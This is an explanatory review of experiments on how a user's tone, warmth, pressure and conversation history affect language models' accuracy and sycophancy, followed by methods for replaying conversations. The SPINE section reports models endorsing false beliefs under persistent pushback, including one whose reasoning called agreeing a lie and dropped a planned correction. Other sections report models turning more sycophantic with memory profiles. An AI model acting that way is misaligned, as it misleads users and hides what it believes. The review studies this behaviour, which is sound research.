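Flash Lite gave the same results in all ten runs of the 570 questions, so the ten runs contain no more information than one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got wrong with the rude prompt and right with the neutral one. The totals imply that the reverse happened on eight. If tone made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 200 tries. That is some evidence that tone mattered, but this was the largest gap among the 21 possible pairs of tones, and the largest of 21 gaps is much more likely to look unusual by chance.

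Those 33 changed answers are about 6% of the questions. If answers changed equally often in other tests, the margin of error on the difference between two tones would be about two points with 570 questions and about seven with 50. The original four-point gap is well within the seven-point margin.

### Flattery, friendship and pressure in coding

Programming is a broader test of helpfulness than multiple-choice questions, and it still has objective answers. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, based their prompts on a questionnaire about how people influence their coworkers. Some prompts flattered the model, some offered it credit in return, and some appealed to friendship ("you've been a really good friend to me"). Others applied pressure by threatening "very negative consequences". The researchers gave these prompts to five models with public parameters,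 along with 1,055 programming-contest problems, and tested the resulting code.

Only the pressure prompts produced significantly less correct code than a plain request. They also led to more security warnings. Flattery and the appeal to friendship made no significant difference to correctness. The analysis used one run per problem and gave each problem its own baseline, so it did not count repeated runs as new evidence.

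The pressure prompts also change more than tone, because they demand work of the "highest possible standard". But that instruction should improve the code, so it probably doesn't explain the decline. On 485 real bugs from software projects, the type of prompt had no significant overall effect on correctness.

The friendship prompt is the closest any of these experiments comes to rapport. In a sample of replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the replies to this prompt tended to be friendlier. So the prompt may have changed how the model sounded without detectably changing how well its code worked.

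*Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026), a study in Google's list of research publications, suggests that politeness does some harm. It tested coding models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5. Compared with neutral prompts, polite prompts lowered correctness by 4.7% and raised sycophancy by 36.4%, while sarcastic prompts lowered correctness by 9.0% and raised sycophancy by 82.5%.

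These percentages are less precise than they sound. Correctness here is a score from 1 to 10, not the share of programs that passed a test. Neutral prompts averaged 5.88, so a drop of 4.7% is about 0.3 points. The abstract gives no starting level for sycophancy, so the 36.4% increase could be from 1.1 to 1.5 or from 5 to 6.8. It also omits who or what assigned the scores and how many prompts the researchers used.

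A judge who saw the user's tone, or who mistook courtesy for sycophancy, could have produced this result. If blind graders found the same increase, it would be important evidence that warmth makes models more sycophantic. Warmth still would not be the only cause, because sarcasm raised the sycophancy score more than twice as much as politeness did.

### Does the effect depend on the neutral prompt?

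All these studies compare tones with a prompt labeled neutral, but that prompt differs between studies. In the first Penn State study it was the question alone, while in the test of reply length it was an instruction to give a single letter. The same tone could therefore score higher than one neutral prompt and lower than the other.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, shows how large this problem can be. The study measures the effect of adding "right?", not of warmth, on how likely a model is to agree with a user about a personal decision, such as what to name a cat. Parikh tested 106 models and tried both options for each decision, so a model's preference for one name would cancel out.

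Changing the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average. The matching change from the neutral question "Should I go with Luna?" lowered it by 17 points. When the prompt mentioned both names, the difference was only about 1 point. Most of this variation came from the neutral questions, which got a yes 31% to 71% of the time depending on the wording.

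The model's age also mattered. With the first of these wordings, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when the user added "right?", while the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Most other model families moved in the same direction. If training can reverse the effect of "right?", it could do the same for "please".

This makes it risky to apply the politeness results to today's models. Apart from Jagannathan and Mirchandani's study, the accuracy tests above used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small, cheap versions. None included the strongest models available in late 2026. In the models tested, courtesy brought no consistent gain in accuracy over a plain request. Insults and threats lowered accuracy more often than they raised it, usually by a few points at most, though some small models lost more than ten points to threats or extravagant flattery.

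### Why one phrase isn't rapport

These experiments directly test the advice to add "please" to a request, because that advice concerns a single phrase. They can't test rapport, because they contain no conversation. In both the first Penn State study and the one by Cai and colleagues, the instruction "Completely forget this session so far" came before each question.

Friendly users may explain more, which is one of the main ways warmth might help. The paired design also removes this difference, because the polite and rude versions contain exactly the same question. That is the right choice for isolating the effect of wording, but the total effect of being a warm user could be larger.

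The effect of tone could also grow or fade as a conversation goes on. One courteous phrase is a small part of the text the model processes, but twenty friendly messages are a large part, so they could affect the answer even if one phrase has almost no effect. Similarly, if one insult lowers the score by three points, twenty insults won't necessarily lower it by sixty.

Multiple-choice tests also leave out most of what could go wrong in a friendly conversation, because the user has no opinion for the model to agree with and no work for it to praise. If warmth makes a model less willing to tell users they are wrong, a four-option anatomy question will not show it.

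## What happens when the tone of several turns is assigned?

To study a friendly conversation rather than a single friendly phrase, researchers have to assign a tone and keep it for several turns. If they assign it at random, they can estimate the joint effect of the warm turns without weighting by comparing the last replies in the warm and plain groups.

### Praise, blame and anger

Only one of the experiments in this section assigned a tone to real people. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited American supervisors online and asked them to use GPT-4o to write a public statement for a company whose toy had led to health complaints. After the first draft, each person asked for improvements twice, in a randomly assigned tone. One group told the model to be proud of its work, one told it to be ashamed, one got angry, and one stayed neutral. Four raters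 then scored the draft's improvement on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Assigned tone | Average improvement | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.86 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.69 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.48 (not significant) |
| Neutral | 2.84 | |

Praise improved the drafts most, but anger improved them almost as much, which is hard to explain if friendliness caused the improvement. The results fit better with the idea that any strong reaction helps, or that the neutral instructions hurt. People in the neutral group had to avoid expressing any emotion, and trying hard to sound objective may have led them to write less detailed requests. The experiment doesn't show how praise compares with the way people normally write.

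The emotional messages may also have contained different requests. An angry person tends to explain what is wrong, perhaps that the statement leaves out what parents should do with the toy, while a neutral person may just ask for a better version. The differences remained after Bernays and colleagues controlled for message length, but two messages of equal length can contain very different requests. If praising the model leads people to write better requests, that counts as an effect of being told to praise it, but the same requests might work just as well in a neutral tone. Editing the recorded messages to change their tone but keep their requests could separate the effect of tone from the effect of the requests.

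The raters weren't told which group a draft came from, but the blinding probably failed because they also had to read the messages to check whether each participant had expressed the assigned emotion. The score measures improvement rather than final quality, so a group that happened to start with weaker drafts had more room to improve.

A second task tested whether tone changes the substance of advice. Participants asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers if the warning might ruin the company and eliminate 200 jobs. Praise did not significantly change the weight the advice gave to the public's or the company's interests. Compared with the neutral group, the angry group got advice that gave less weight to the public's interest, and the blaming group got advice that gave less weight to the company's. However, the overall differences between the four groups fell just short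 of significance, and GPT-4o scored its own answers. The paper's abstract also mixes up which tone affected which interest.

Bernays and colleagues also found that the assigned tone carried over to people. At the end, participants wrote an email to a subordinate who had forgotten a testing step. Those who had blamed the model wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it (2.08 versus 1.21 on a five-point scale). A user's tone can therefore outlast the conversation that caused it, which would make warmth in a log look more like a stable trait than it is.

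### How exclusions can undo random assignment

Two hundred people completed the Zurich experiment, but the main analysis includes only 131. Two failed an attention check, and Bernays and colleagues dropped another 64 for not asking the model for a public statement of about 400 words. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay comparable when a third of the participants are left out of the analysis.

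Suppose 50 people get the praise instructions and 50 get the neutral ones, and half of each group are careful and half careless. Careful people get an improvement of 4 and careless people an improvement of 2, whatever their tone, so both groups average 3. The researchers then drop 32 careless people for not following instructions. If 16 come from each group, both averages rise to 3.47.

But the praise instructions might be more distracting, so that 24 of the 32 come from the praise group and only 8 from the neutral group. The averages are then 3.92 and 3.19, a gap of 0.73. This is nearly as large as the real gap between praise and neutral, even though tone had no effect.

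Such a lopsided split is unlikely, and the exclusions may have been harmless. People failed the requirement at the first draft, before they had to express any emotion. If they hadn't yet read the emotion instructions, their assigned tone couldn't have influenced who failed. Bernays and colleagues don't report when people read those instructions or how many exclusions came from each group, and either fact would help settle the matter. A safer analysis would keep everyone in their assigned group, for example by counting people who never asked for a statement as getting no improvement, and check whether the result still holds.

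### A polite or rude history

Researchers can avoid the problem of careless participants by writing the messages themselves. *No Universal Courtesy* does this with PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish that ask for explanations and advice in five tones. Five models answered each prompt after a polite conversation, after an impolite one, and with no history, which produced 22,500 replies.

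In English, replies after a polite history scored 0.030 higher than replies after an impolite one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical scores were around 0.6, so the improvement is about 5%. The tone of the current prompt made no significant difference in English. In Hindi and Spanish, the history made no significant difference, and in Spanish the scores after polite and impolite histories were within 0.001 of each other.

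How much the English result matters depends on what the score measures. It is the average of eight automatic scores:

- coherence, or how similar each sentence is to the next
- clarity, or how grammatical the sentences are
- depth, or how widely the words range in meaning
- responsiveness, or how well a classifier thinks the reply fits the prompt
- context retention, or how similar the reply is to the user's earlier prompts
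- freedom from toxic language
- conciseness
- readability

None of these checks whether an explanation is true. A fluent and completely wrong account of how vaccines work could get an excellent score.

Context retention is a problem for the no-history condition, because there are no earlier prompts to compare the reply with. The published tables still give that condition a context retention score, which averages 0.52 in English, compared with 0.61 after a polite history and 0.62 after an impolite one. Because the total is an average of eight scores, this difference alone raises it by about 0.011 after either kind of history. The full difference in total between polite history and no history was 0.023, which wasn't significant. Some of the no-history totals also don't match the scores they are supposed to average. For one set of Gemini replies, the eight scores average 0.556, but the printed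 total is 0.606.

The comparison between polite and impolite histories is fairer, since both have earlier prompts. In averages of the published English scores, depth fell from 0.62 after a polite history to 0.46 after an impolite one, which accounts for 0.020 of the 0.030 gap. Responsiveness fell from 0.76 to 0.67, which accounts for 0.011. The differences in the other six scores roughly cancel out.

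So two-thirds of the benefit of a polite history comes from replies whose words are more spread out in meaning. That spread might reflect a richer explanation, but a rambling one could score just as well. PLUM gives some evidence that the tone of earlier turns changes how models write in English, and much weaker evidence that it changes how good the answers are.

### Eighteen thousand simulated cooks

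In PLUM, the earlier turns are a fixed background to one final prompt. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, simulated whole conversations, with one language model playing a home cook and another playing the assistant. They based four of the cook's styles on 30 real chats in which people followed recipes with help from a hidden human. They added an impolite style because nobody in those chats had been rude. The simulation covered six recipes and three small assistant models, with 200 conversations for each combination.

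The outcomes were the length of the replies and the number of separate facts they contained. The ranges below cover the three assistant models.

| Cook's style | Words per recipe step | Facts per recipe step |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking | 58 to 77 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Hyperpolite | 53 to 70 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Impolite | 44 to 66 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Polite and engaged | 38 to 53 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Hyper-efficient | 30 to 43 | 1.5 to 1.9 |

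The engagement-seeking style has the most facts but is not the politest. Its cooks ask many questions and rarely say "please", while hyper-efficient cooks mostly type messages like "next". Cooks could ask up to two questions at each step, and those who ask more will usually learn more. The styles are compound treatments that vary more than tone, and the number of questions could explain much of the difference between the top and bottom rows.

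The polite and impolite styles make a better test of tone, although they also differ in how much the cook engages with the answers. Impolite cooks got replies that were 16% to 32% longer than those of polite and engaged cooks, with about the same number of facts. Depending on the model, the polite cooks got between 4% fewer facts and 8% more. Impolite cooks also got 21% to 33% fewer facts for each unit of energy the assistant used. (The paper's abstract gives "up to 48%", which is how many more facts the polite cooks got.)

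Rudeness therefore made these small models wordier but not much more or less informative. Elsweiler and colleagues didn't check whether the facts were correct, so a wrong oven temperature would count as much as a right one.

### Two weeks of real conversation

Neither PLUM nor the cooking study gave the user an opinion for the model to agree with. Studies of sycophancy over several turns do, but they mostly vary things other than warmth, such as how much information the model has about the user.

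In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then placed each student's conversation in front of ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

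They also tried two alternatives to the real conversations. One was unrelated text of the same length, made from artificial chats about facts and writing tasks. The other was a memory profile, a summary of what the conversation revealed about the student. The results for three of the five models follow.

| | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies with no context | 73% | 30% | 61% |
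| Change with unrelated text | +5 points | +9 points | +15 points |
| Change with real conversation | +4 points | +12 points | +25 points |
| Change with memory profile | +16 points | +45 points | not significant |

For Gemini, unrelated text accounts for 9 of the 12 points that a real conversation added. At most 3 points are left for everything specific to the student, including personal details, opinions and tone. For GPT-4.1 Mini, nothing is left. Without the unrelated text for comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole increase to a growing relationship between the user and the model.

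The Llama results need more caution because Jain and colleagues dropped the long contexts that made Llama produce gibberish. They dropped 55% of the unrelated texts and 38% of the real conversations, so the increases of 15 and 25 points come from differently selected sets.

Memory profiles had the largest effects, adding 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, while the full conversation added only 2. A profile is far shorter than the conversation it summarises, so length can't explain the difference. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which makes this another compound treatment. Either the instruction or the information about the student may have made a model more agreeable. Neither real conversations nor memory profiles significantly changed GPT-5.1's replies.

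Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. The students rated how closely explanations of topics such as immigration and taxes matched their own politics. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could correctly guess their politics. This kind of sycophancy seems to require personal information, whereas models sometimes gave more agreeable advice without any.

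None of this measures the effect of warmth, because the students wrote however they liked. Jain and colleagues could score how friendly each student was and check whether friendlier conversations raised sycophancy more. That test would be weak with 38 students, and a friendly student might also reveal more personal information.

### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

Disagreement is easier to assign than friendliness, and it has large effects. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and never backs down. In 100 conversations, the user believes a factual error, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another 100, the user asks for advice that assumes a stereotype. The simulated user writes a new argument after each reply, for up to 25 turns or until the model being tested endorses the false belief.

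| | Factual mistake, by turn 5 | Factual mistake, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A few of the failures on factual mistakes aren't sycophancy, because in 2% to 8% of those conversations the model's first reply lacked the right answer before the user had argued. The rest of the increase shows that a five-turn test can miss many failures.

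Some of these failures were dishonest as well as wrong. Three of the four models in the table showed some of their reasoning, and Tang and colleagues checked it when each model gave in. For factual mistakes, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% of the cases they could check for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for DeepSeek and Gemini. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek gave in at turn 12 even though its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie. The reasoning also included a plan for a corrective note, which the reply left out.

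Length and disagreement increase together in this experiment, so the table can't show how much each contributes. A comparison group could have 20 turns of ordinary conversation before the disagreement starts. If those models gave in as quickly as models in a new conversation, the effect would come from the amount of arguing rather than the length of the conversation.

SPINE comes closest to testing tone in its analysis of the user's tactics. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. The tactics weren't randomised, because the simulated user chose each one after reading the previous reply. If it saved emotional appeals for conversations in which the model's position was already weakening, they would look more powerful than they are. Even a randomised comparison wouldn't isolate warmth, since an emotional appeal can be friendly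 or hostile.

Tang and colleagues assigned how the simulated user produced its arguments. On the factual mistakes, DeepSeek gave in by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the arguments responded to its replies, but in only 20% when the follow-ups came from a fixed script. A warmth experiment that uses the same friendly messages regardless of the replies might therefore underestimate the effect a friendly person could have.

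### When an effect changes direction

A factor can have opposite effects in a single prompt and in a conversation. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found this for fake medical evidence. They gave five models 500 medical questions, along with a false claim from the user. The claim came with the question in single-turn trials and as an objection to the model's answer in multi-turn trials. The user offered no evidence, one invented article, or several invented guidelines.

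| | Single turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One fake source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several fake sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |

The percentages show how often the model sided with the false claim. Fake evidence made a model more likely to do so in a single turn, but less likely after it had answered. In their written reasoning, the models scrutinized the evidence more when it came after an answer, which may explain the difference. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, as one fake source raised its multi-turn rate from 7.91% to 12.55%.

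The multi-turn trials include only cases in which the model's first answer was correct. This is another exclusion after assignment, but it doesn't bias the comparison between kinds of evidence, because the evidence appeared only in the second turn and couldn't have affected which first answers were correct.

The selection complicates comparisons between the two columns because the single-turn trials include questions that the model can't answer, and fake evidence may be most persuasive on those. That alone could make the effect of fake evidence look different in the two settings. Ping and colleagues could check this by limiting the single-turn trials to questions that the same model got right in the multi-turn ones.

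The effect of politeness on sycophancy could reverse in the same way, so its effect in single prompts is a poor guide to its effect in conversations.

### What nobody has randomised yet

The experiments described so far have assigned the user's warmth and measured these outcomes:

| | One message | Several scripted or simulated messages | Several messages that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Many experiments | *No Universal Courtesy*; Elsweiler and colleagues | Bernays and colleagues |
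| Honesty | None | None | None |
| Sycophancy | Jagannathan and Mirchandani | None | None |

The entries for helpfulness over several turns are also weaker than they look, because they cover writing style, the number of facts and how much a draft improved, but not whether the answers were correct. The empty cells for sycophancy matter most for rapport, because a friendly conversation could plausibly make a model less likely to correct the user.

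A direct test would randomly assign whether the user's messages are warm or plain for, say, ten turns of ordinary work, and whether the user then makes a true or false claim. The tasks, personal details and message lengths would be the same in every condition, so they could not explain a difference between the warm and plain conversations.

The true claims are needed because a model that agrees more often isn't necessarily more sycophantic. If ten warm turns raised agreement with false claims from 20% to 40% but left agreement with true claims at 90%, the model would have become worse at telling them apart. If agreement with true claims also rose, from 70% to 90%, warmth would have made the model more agreeable in general, and the added agreement with true claims would be an improvement.

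Testing honesty also requires knowing what the model would have answered without the preceding conversation. Researchers could ask each question several times in new conversations and keep only those the model reliably gets right. If they do this before assigning a tone, the selection can't differ between the warm and plain groups. They could then check whether a model that gives in after warm turns still has the right answer in its reasoning, as Tang and colleagues did.

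Running the test with real people would be harder, because they may not keep up an assigned tone for ten turns. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues with 1,684 participants, whose politeness faded faster with an AI than with another person. Researchers would still need to compare the groups as assigned. If they dropped the people who stopped being friendly, they would lose many of those who got bad replies, and the warm group would look better than it was.

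## How can replaying a conversation isolate the effect of one message?

In a *replay*, researchers restart a recorded conversation from a chosen point, change one of the user's messages, and let the model generate its replies again. This way, they don't have to rely on people to keep up an assigned tone.

Researchers can replay a conversation to the same point twice, add a warm message in one run and a plain one in the other, and compare the model's replies. Everything the model has to go on is in the context, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. The same comparison isn't possible with a therapist, who can't return to the moment before a hostile remark and hear a friendly one instead.

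Researchers can't replay a human conversation with one message changed. Rafiuddin and Sen (2026), in *C³T*, studied how corrections and attacks affect the mood of later posts in social media threads. They couldn't rerun a thread without the attack, so they trained a model to predict what the replies would have been like. Those predictions show causal effects only if attacks were effectively random across posts, given everything recorded about the thread.

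*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in experiments where people talk to an AI and then report their attitudes. A person's traits affect both how the conversation goes and how they feel afterwards, and the transcript rarely shows all of those traits. This is much less of a problem when the outcome is the model's reply, because a user's skill or mood can affect the reply only through the context, which is identical in both versions except for the changed message.

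To replay a conversation, the researcher needs its whole context, including the operator's hidden instructions and any stored memory. A coding agent also needs the project's files as they were when the message was sent. Both versions of the conversation have to go to the same version of the model.

### From a recorded opening to an estimate

Call a recorded conversation up to and including the message to be changed an *opening*. A replay study of warmth could then have six steps:

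1. Draw a random sample of openings from a log.
2. Write a warm and a plain version of the last message, with the same request and the same facts.
3. Ask people to check that the two versions have the same content, and drop any pair that fails before generating replies.
4. Generate several replies to each version with the same settings.
5. Have blind graders score the replies for helpfulness, honesty and sycophancy.
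6. Subtract the average score for the plain version from the average for the warm one, and average these differences over all openings.

With $N$ openings and $K$ replies to each version, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_{ik}(\text{warm}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_{ik}(\text{plain})\right]$$

Suppose there are 500 openings, and a reply succeeds 70% of the time. With one reply to each version, and no connection between the two replies in a pair, the standard error of the difference is

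$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

That is 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of almost six points. Such a study would usually miss a true effect of three points.

Generating ten replies to each version cuts the error from random draws to at most 0.9 points. This error will be smaller if some openings are easier than others, because a model's results vary less on a task where it nearly always succeeds than on one where it succeeds 70% of the time.

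As with repeated runs of single prompts, generating more replies doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from variation in the effect itself. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across openings, a sample of 500 openings leaves an error of 0.9 points however many replies the researcher generates. The two parts of the error together come to about 1.3 points.

That study uses 10,000 replies. Spreading them over 5,000 openings, with one reply to each version, would reduce the total error to about 0.9 points. Generating many replies per opening therefore makes sense mainly when openings are scarce, or when checking a pair of messages costs more than generating the replies.

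### Three effects of the same message

Fresh and Shin separate several estimands that researchers tend to confuse in experiments on conversations, such as the effect of one message given the conversation so far and the effect of a whole conversation. A warm message in turn $t$ has at least three effects worth estimating.

The simplest is its effect on the next reply, which is what the six steps estimate. Another is its effect on the final result when every later user message stays as recorded. If $Q_T$ is the quality of the last reply and $u$ stands for the recorded later messages, this is

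$$E[Q_T(\text{warm}, u) - Q_T(\text{plain}, u)]$$

The third effect allows the user to respond to what the model does. If $U(\text{warm})$ stands for the messages the user would go on to write after the warm version, and $U(\text{plain})$ for those after the plain one, it is

$$E[Q_T(\text{warm}, U(\text{warm})) - Q_T(\text{plain}, U(\text{plain}))]$$

The second and third effects can be very different. Suppose a warm request gets working code 70% of the time and a plain one 60%. In the recording, the code worked, so the user's next message was "Great, now write the documentation." If the replay keeps that message even when the new code fails, nobody reports the failure, and the gap in final success rates stays at ten points. A real user would report the error. If that leads to a fix 80% of the time, the success rates rise to 94% and 92%, and the gap shrinks to two points.

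The third effect could also be larger than the second. A better reply might put the user in a good mood and lead them to explain the next problem more patiently. Anyone deciding how to treat a model over a whole task would want to know the third effect, but it is the hardest to estimate because estimating it requires a user who can respond.

Rapport also builds up over many messages. A researcher could rewrite all the user's messages in an opening, keep the model's recorded replies, and generate only the next reply. This would estimate the effect of accumulated friendliness in the user's text, excluding any effect through the model's earlier replies. A few of those replies would look odd, such as a "You're welcome!" after a message that no longer contains thanks.

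### Changing the tone and nothing else

Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, took 15,961 first prompts from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4-Turbo make the polite prompts non-polite and the non-polite ones polite, then sent both versions of each prompt to the same model.

Replies to polite prompts were about 14 tokens shorter, out of nearly 500. For 20 of the pairs, 401 people rated the replies' quality, and the averages were almost the same (5.26 out of 7 for polite prompts and 5.37 for non-polite ones). But the raters could see the prompts, and 20 pairs are too few to detect a small difference.

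A rewrite meant to change only tone can easily change more. Alavi and colleagues dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than five tokens, then read 100 of the dropped pairs. Most of the larger differences arose because GPT-4-Turbo had corrected the user's grammar while changing the politeness. The researchers also used software to compare the meanings of the two versions, and the average similarity was 0.932 out of 1. This kind of score can stay high when a rewrite loses one important word, such as "not", so it can't replace reading the pairs.

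The two versions also differed in who wrote them. Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote about four-fifths of the polite versions, while people wrote about four-fifths of the non-polite ones. If the model responds differently to text in its own style, this could explain part of the 14-token difference.

The remedy is to rewrite both versions, so that the plain message is a paraphrase too. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) includes such a control. The experiment changes one message in a recorded online discussion and measures how this affects the opinion a language model simulates for another participant. One version of the message is only a light paraphrase. Three people also checked whether 540 rewrites were coherent and still on the same subject.

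Replays can detect large effects of small changes in wording. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used messages from people who had played the board game Othello with GPT-5.5 as a coach. An AI model rewrote single messages to change the type of request, while the earlier conversation and the board stayed the same.

| Original message | Rewritten message | What the coach did | Original | Rewritten |
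|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the next move | Asks about the last move | Described the board | 16% | 94% |
| Asks whether a certain move is good | Asks for the best move | Named the best move | 46% | 94% |
| Asks for the best move | Asks whether a certain move is good | Named the best move | 94% | 74% |

The first two rewrites also had effects in the same direction when three other models served as the coach. The replays measured only what the coach did next, so they don't show whether any of this helped people play better.

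The bottom two rows should be read with caution. The coach named the best move 46% of the time when participants asked whether a certain move was good, but 74% of the time when the AI rewriter had produced that kind of question. The messages came from different points in the games, which may explain some of the difference. But the rewriter also had to add content. It turned "Okay what should I do next?" into "Okay should I play a7 next?", which names a move the participant hadn't mentioned.

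Studies of tone can use the same check. If a warm message written by a user and a plain message rewritten to be warm get very different replies at similar points in a conversation, the rewriting has probably changed something besides warmth.

Even a good rewrite can change more than one thing at once, a problem that Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. For example, "Thanks, this is coming together nicely" is warmer than a bare request, but it also gives the model feedback that its work so far is right. Using several warm versions with different wording helps, as it does with single prompts.

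Fresh and Shin also point out that a message's meaning depends on what came before it. "Thanks, that's great" is friendly after a correct answer and probably sarcastic after the third failure, so whoever rewrites the message has to read the conversation up to that point first.

### Why the unchanged message needs a replay too

Models can give different replies to identical text, often even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. A researcher who compares a rewritten replay only with the original recording will count these random differences as effects of the rewrite, so the researcher has to replay the original wording as well.

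*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the closest existing study to a tone-only replay of a conversation, shows how large these differences can be. Seven AI players, all running a DeepSeek model, played Werewolf, a game in which the village tries to identify two hidden werewolves and vote them out. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one player's messages rewritten to be blunt or friendly. A friendly rewrite might add "let's stick together on this one" to a call for a vote.

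In replays of a day with no rewriting, 16.0% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. The share was 1.0 point higher with blunt rewriting (95% confidence interval -0.9 to 2.8) and 1.4 points lower with friendly rewriting (-3.2 to 0.4). Without the unchanged replays for comparison, friendliness would have appeared to alter nearly 15% of the votes.

After correcting for the number of tests, tone had no significant effect on votes, night-time actions or trust. In an exploratory analysis, village players trusted the friendly speaker 0.08 points less on a ten-point scale. This difference may be due to chance, but friendliness could well look suspicious in a game about hidden enemies.

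This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the study measured how other AI players voted, not how well anyone did a task. The rewrites were also imperfect. Two researchers reviewed a sample, and both judged that the meaning had survived in 85% of the friendly versions and 70% of the blunt ones. But they hardly agreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more about which kind of politeness each message used (0.77). This suggests that people can recognise tone more reliably than they can confirm that nothing else has changed.

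Unchanged replays matter even more when researchers choose conversations that went badly. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time. If a researcher reruns its failures with a friendlier message, about half will succeed, even if friendliness has no effect.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) edited the model's side of recorded conversations in which a simulated user revealed the requirements of a task over several turns. They replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", kept the later user messages, and regenerated all of the model's later replies.

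They did this in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got all the requirements at once. The edits raised the final score by an average of 0.148 over the recorded results, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 40 conversations with one of the five models, Qwen3-14B, they also ran replays without the edit. The gain over those replays was 0.085 (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of the 219 edits in this comparison, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference.

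The result of a single edit isn't reliable either. The researchers took the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and repeated it twice at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (positive, negative or none) all three times.

These edits removed a whole reply, a much bigger change than adding a thank-you to a message, but they show that what a model wrote earlier can affect how a task ends. The size of the effect had almost no relationship to how far back the replaced reply was (a correlation of -0.005). If a warm message changes the model's next reply, the consequences could therefore appear many turns later, and a replay that stops at that reply would miss them.

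### When the user is simulated

To estimate the third effect, researchers need later messages that respond to the new replies. The original users are rarely available, so researchers can use another language model to simulate them.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays 89 recorded sessions with coding agents, using a new agent and a simulated user. From each recording, the system infers what the user wanted, what made them accept or reject the agent's work, and what led them to make each request. During the replay, the simulated user objects to an early commit, for example, only if the new agent makes one.

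Kim and colleagues replayed each session with a simulated user and each of two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. They scored each replay by how many of the user's goals the agent met and how many messages it took. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the simulated user couldn't tell the agents apart. With the three other simulators they tested, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, not significantly better than chance.

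The simulated users were less convincing as copies of particular people. An AI judge gave their replies an average of 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user had written at the same point. When they wrote three replies in a row, the score fell to 44.9. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

Sixteen people also read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found the simulated user wordier or more formal than they were.

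A simulated user can also write like a real person but change the conversation differently. Li, Bianchi and colleagues tried simulating whole Othello players before rewriting single messages. The simulated players' writing style was very similar to that of real people. But the coach was less likely to name the best move when real players thought aloud (0.44 times the odds) and more likely to when simulated players did (2.22 times the odds).

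For a study of warmth, the simulated user's mood would have to change realistically too. The SWE-WhatIf simulator copies features such as formality and punctuation from the whole recorded session, and that fixed profile doesn't show how the user's tone would change if the agent did better. Researchers could test a simulator by giving it the first half of many recorded conversations and checking whether the simulated users become friendly or hostile at the same turns as the real ones. If they don't, the simulator's estimate of the third effect could easily be worse than an estimate based on the recorded messages.

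### Which conversations get replayed?

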